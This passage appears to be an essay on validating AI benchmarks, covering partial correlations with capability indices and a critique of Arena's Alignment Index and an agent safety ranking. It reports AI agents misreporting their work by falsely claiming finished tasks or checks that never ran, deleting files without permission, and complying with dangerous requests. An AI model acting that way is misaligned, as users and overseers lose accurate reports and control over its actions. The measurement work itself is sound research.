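A developer who recommends a benchmark because it agrees with people's rankings should first report how well an existing capability index agrees with the same rankings for the same models, and then give the partial correlation between the benchmark and the rankings, controlling for the index. The same correlation of 0.93 between a benchmark and Arena can go with very different partial correlations. If the index correlates at 0.95 with Arena and 0.97 with the benchmark, the partial correlation is 0.11, and the benchmark has added very little. If those two correlations are 0.70 and 0.75, the partial correlation is 0.86, which would be hard to attribute to capability unless the index were very poor.

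The benchmark's incremental validity is worth reporting too, mainly for buyers who only want a better forecast of popularity.

A benchmark's developer should report agreement among closely rated models separately, because few people need help choosing between models as far apart as GPT-4o and MPT-7B-Chat. The developer could take all pairs of models within 50 rating points of each other and report how many the benchmark puts in the right order. Votes are noisy, so even a perfect benchmark would order some pairs differently from the votes. To estimate how many, the developer could split the votes randomly in half and check how often the two halves agree. Ni and colleagues made a similar comparison across the full range of models and found that MixEval-Hard agreed with Arena's overall ranking slightly better than Arena's own English-language ranking did. At that level, a further gain in correlation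 is hardly evidence of a closer match to human preference.

The agreement also needs checking again after developers have had time to train for the benchmark. For example, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard but not its MMLU score. Arena replied that Arena-Hard is not representative of Chatbot Arena, which seems to conflict with the 0.99 correlation between the two. Both can be true if the correlation was measured on models that nobody had trained for the test.

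A developer who claims that a benchmark measures one quality, such as honesty, should also publish how well its scores correlate with people's ratings of another, such as helpfulness. Readers could then make the comparison that Campbell and Fiske proposed. The raters must be able to tell the two qualities apart, which the people who rated the seven voice assistants hardly did.

### Arena's Alignment Index

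Arena now publishes a score for something other than preference. In October 2026 it introduced the Alignment Index, which Arena (2026) describes as comparing 27 models across 90,000 real sessions with AI agents. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the index tracks three kinds of misconduct: taking actions the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task, which Arena calls deceptive completion. Examples include deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that never took place.

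Arena reports that alignment has improved across generations of models. Capability has improved too, so the trend could have appeared because developers made models more trustworthy or because the index largely follows capability. Neither Arena's summary nor IT之家's report compares the index with a measure of capability.

The leading models are only weak evidence about whether alignment rankings follow capability. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first Alignment Index, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth. Later that month, Claude Opus 5.5 came first in the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The model ranked most capable was therefore not the one ranked best aligned. But if the two rankings of 27 models were otherwise identical, moving the first model to sixth place would still leave a rank correlation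 of 0.99.

Deceptive completion is especially likely to depend on capability, because an agent that finishes its task has no failure to hide. Suppose agent A fails 40 of 100 tasks and conceals 10% of its failures, while agent B fails 10 and conceals 30%. A makes four false claims and B makes three, so B looks better even though it is three times as likely to lie when it fails. Someone handing over work may care most about the total number of false claims, but judging whether newer models are more honest requires the share of failures that each model conceals.

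Arena is well placed to make the comparison because it assigns models to sessions at random in its main agent rankings, so no model gets easier work on average. Without random assignment, comparisons between models are unreliable, a limitation that *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* acknowledges for its own data. If the Alignment Index uses the same randomised sessions, differences in the tasks can't explain its ranking. Random assignment doesn't remove differences in capability, though, and a weaker model may need more turns to satisfy the user, which gives it more opportunities to do something wrong.

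Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) already ranks 69 models on real coding work, so Arena could correlate it with the Alignment Index for the models they share. Artificial Analysis's index would be a useful outside check, but 5% of it measures how well models avoid false answers. That overlaps with what the Alignment Index is meant to measure, so researchers should remove that part before using the index to hold capability constant. Even then, 27 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it were at least 0.53.

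Small differences in rank may be due to chance. Ninety thousand sessions, if spread evenly, would give each model about 3,300. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of sessions. At about that rate, two models' rates would have to differ by roughly 0.7 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

It is also unclear whether the three kinds of misconduct belong in one score. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human control, and found a general alignment factor that accounted for a substantial part of the differences. This factor could come from one underlying disposition, from general capability, or from a halo effect in the language models that scored the behaviour. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could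 check whether models that rarely make false claims in Arena's sessions also do well on separate tests of honesty, and whether that link is stronger than the one between honesty and unauthorised actions.

A newer ranking from Arena could help. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Arena gave 15 open models 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations, five times each, in an isolated environment. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied least often, at 3.6%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash most often, at 44.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open model in Artificial Analysis's index, had the second-lowest rate, 8.4%.

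Capability probably affects this ranking differently. Another set of models scored each run by whether the agent had really helped, so an agent too weak to carry out a scam may look safe. In the Alignment Index, by contrast, a weak agent has more failures to conceal. If the same models did well on both rankings, capability would explain that agreement less convincingly than it explains agreement between two tests that both reward competence.
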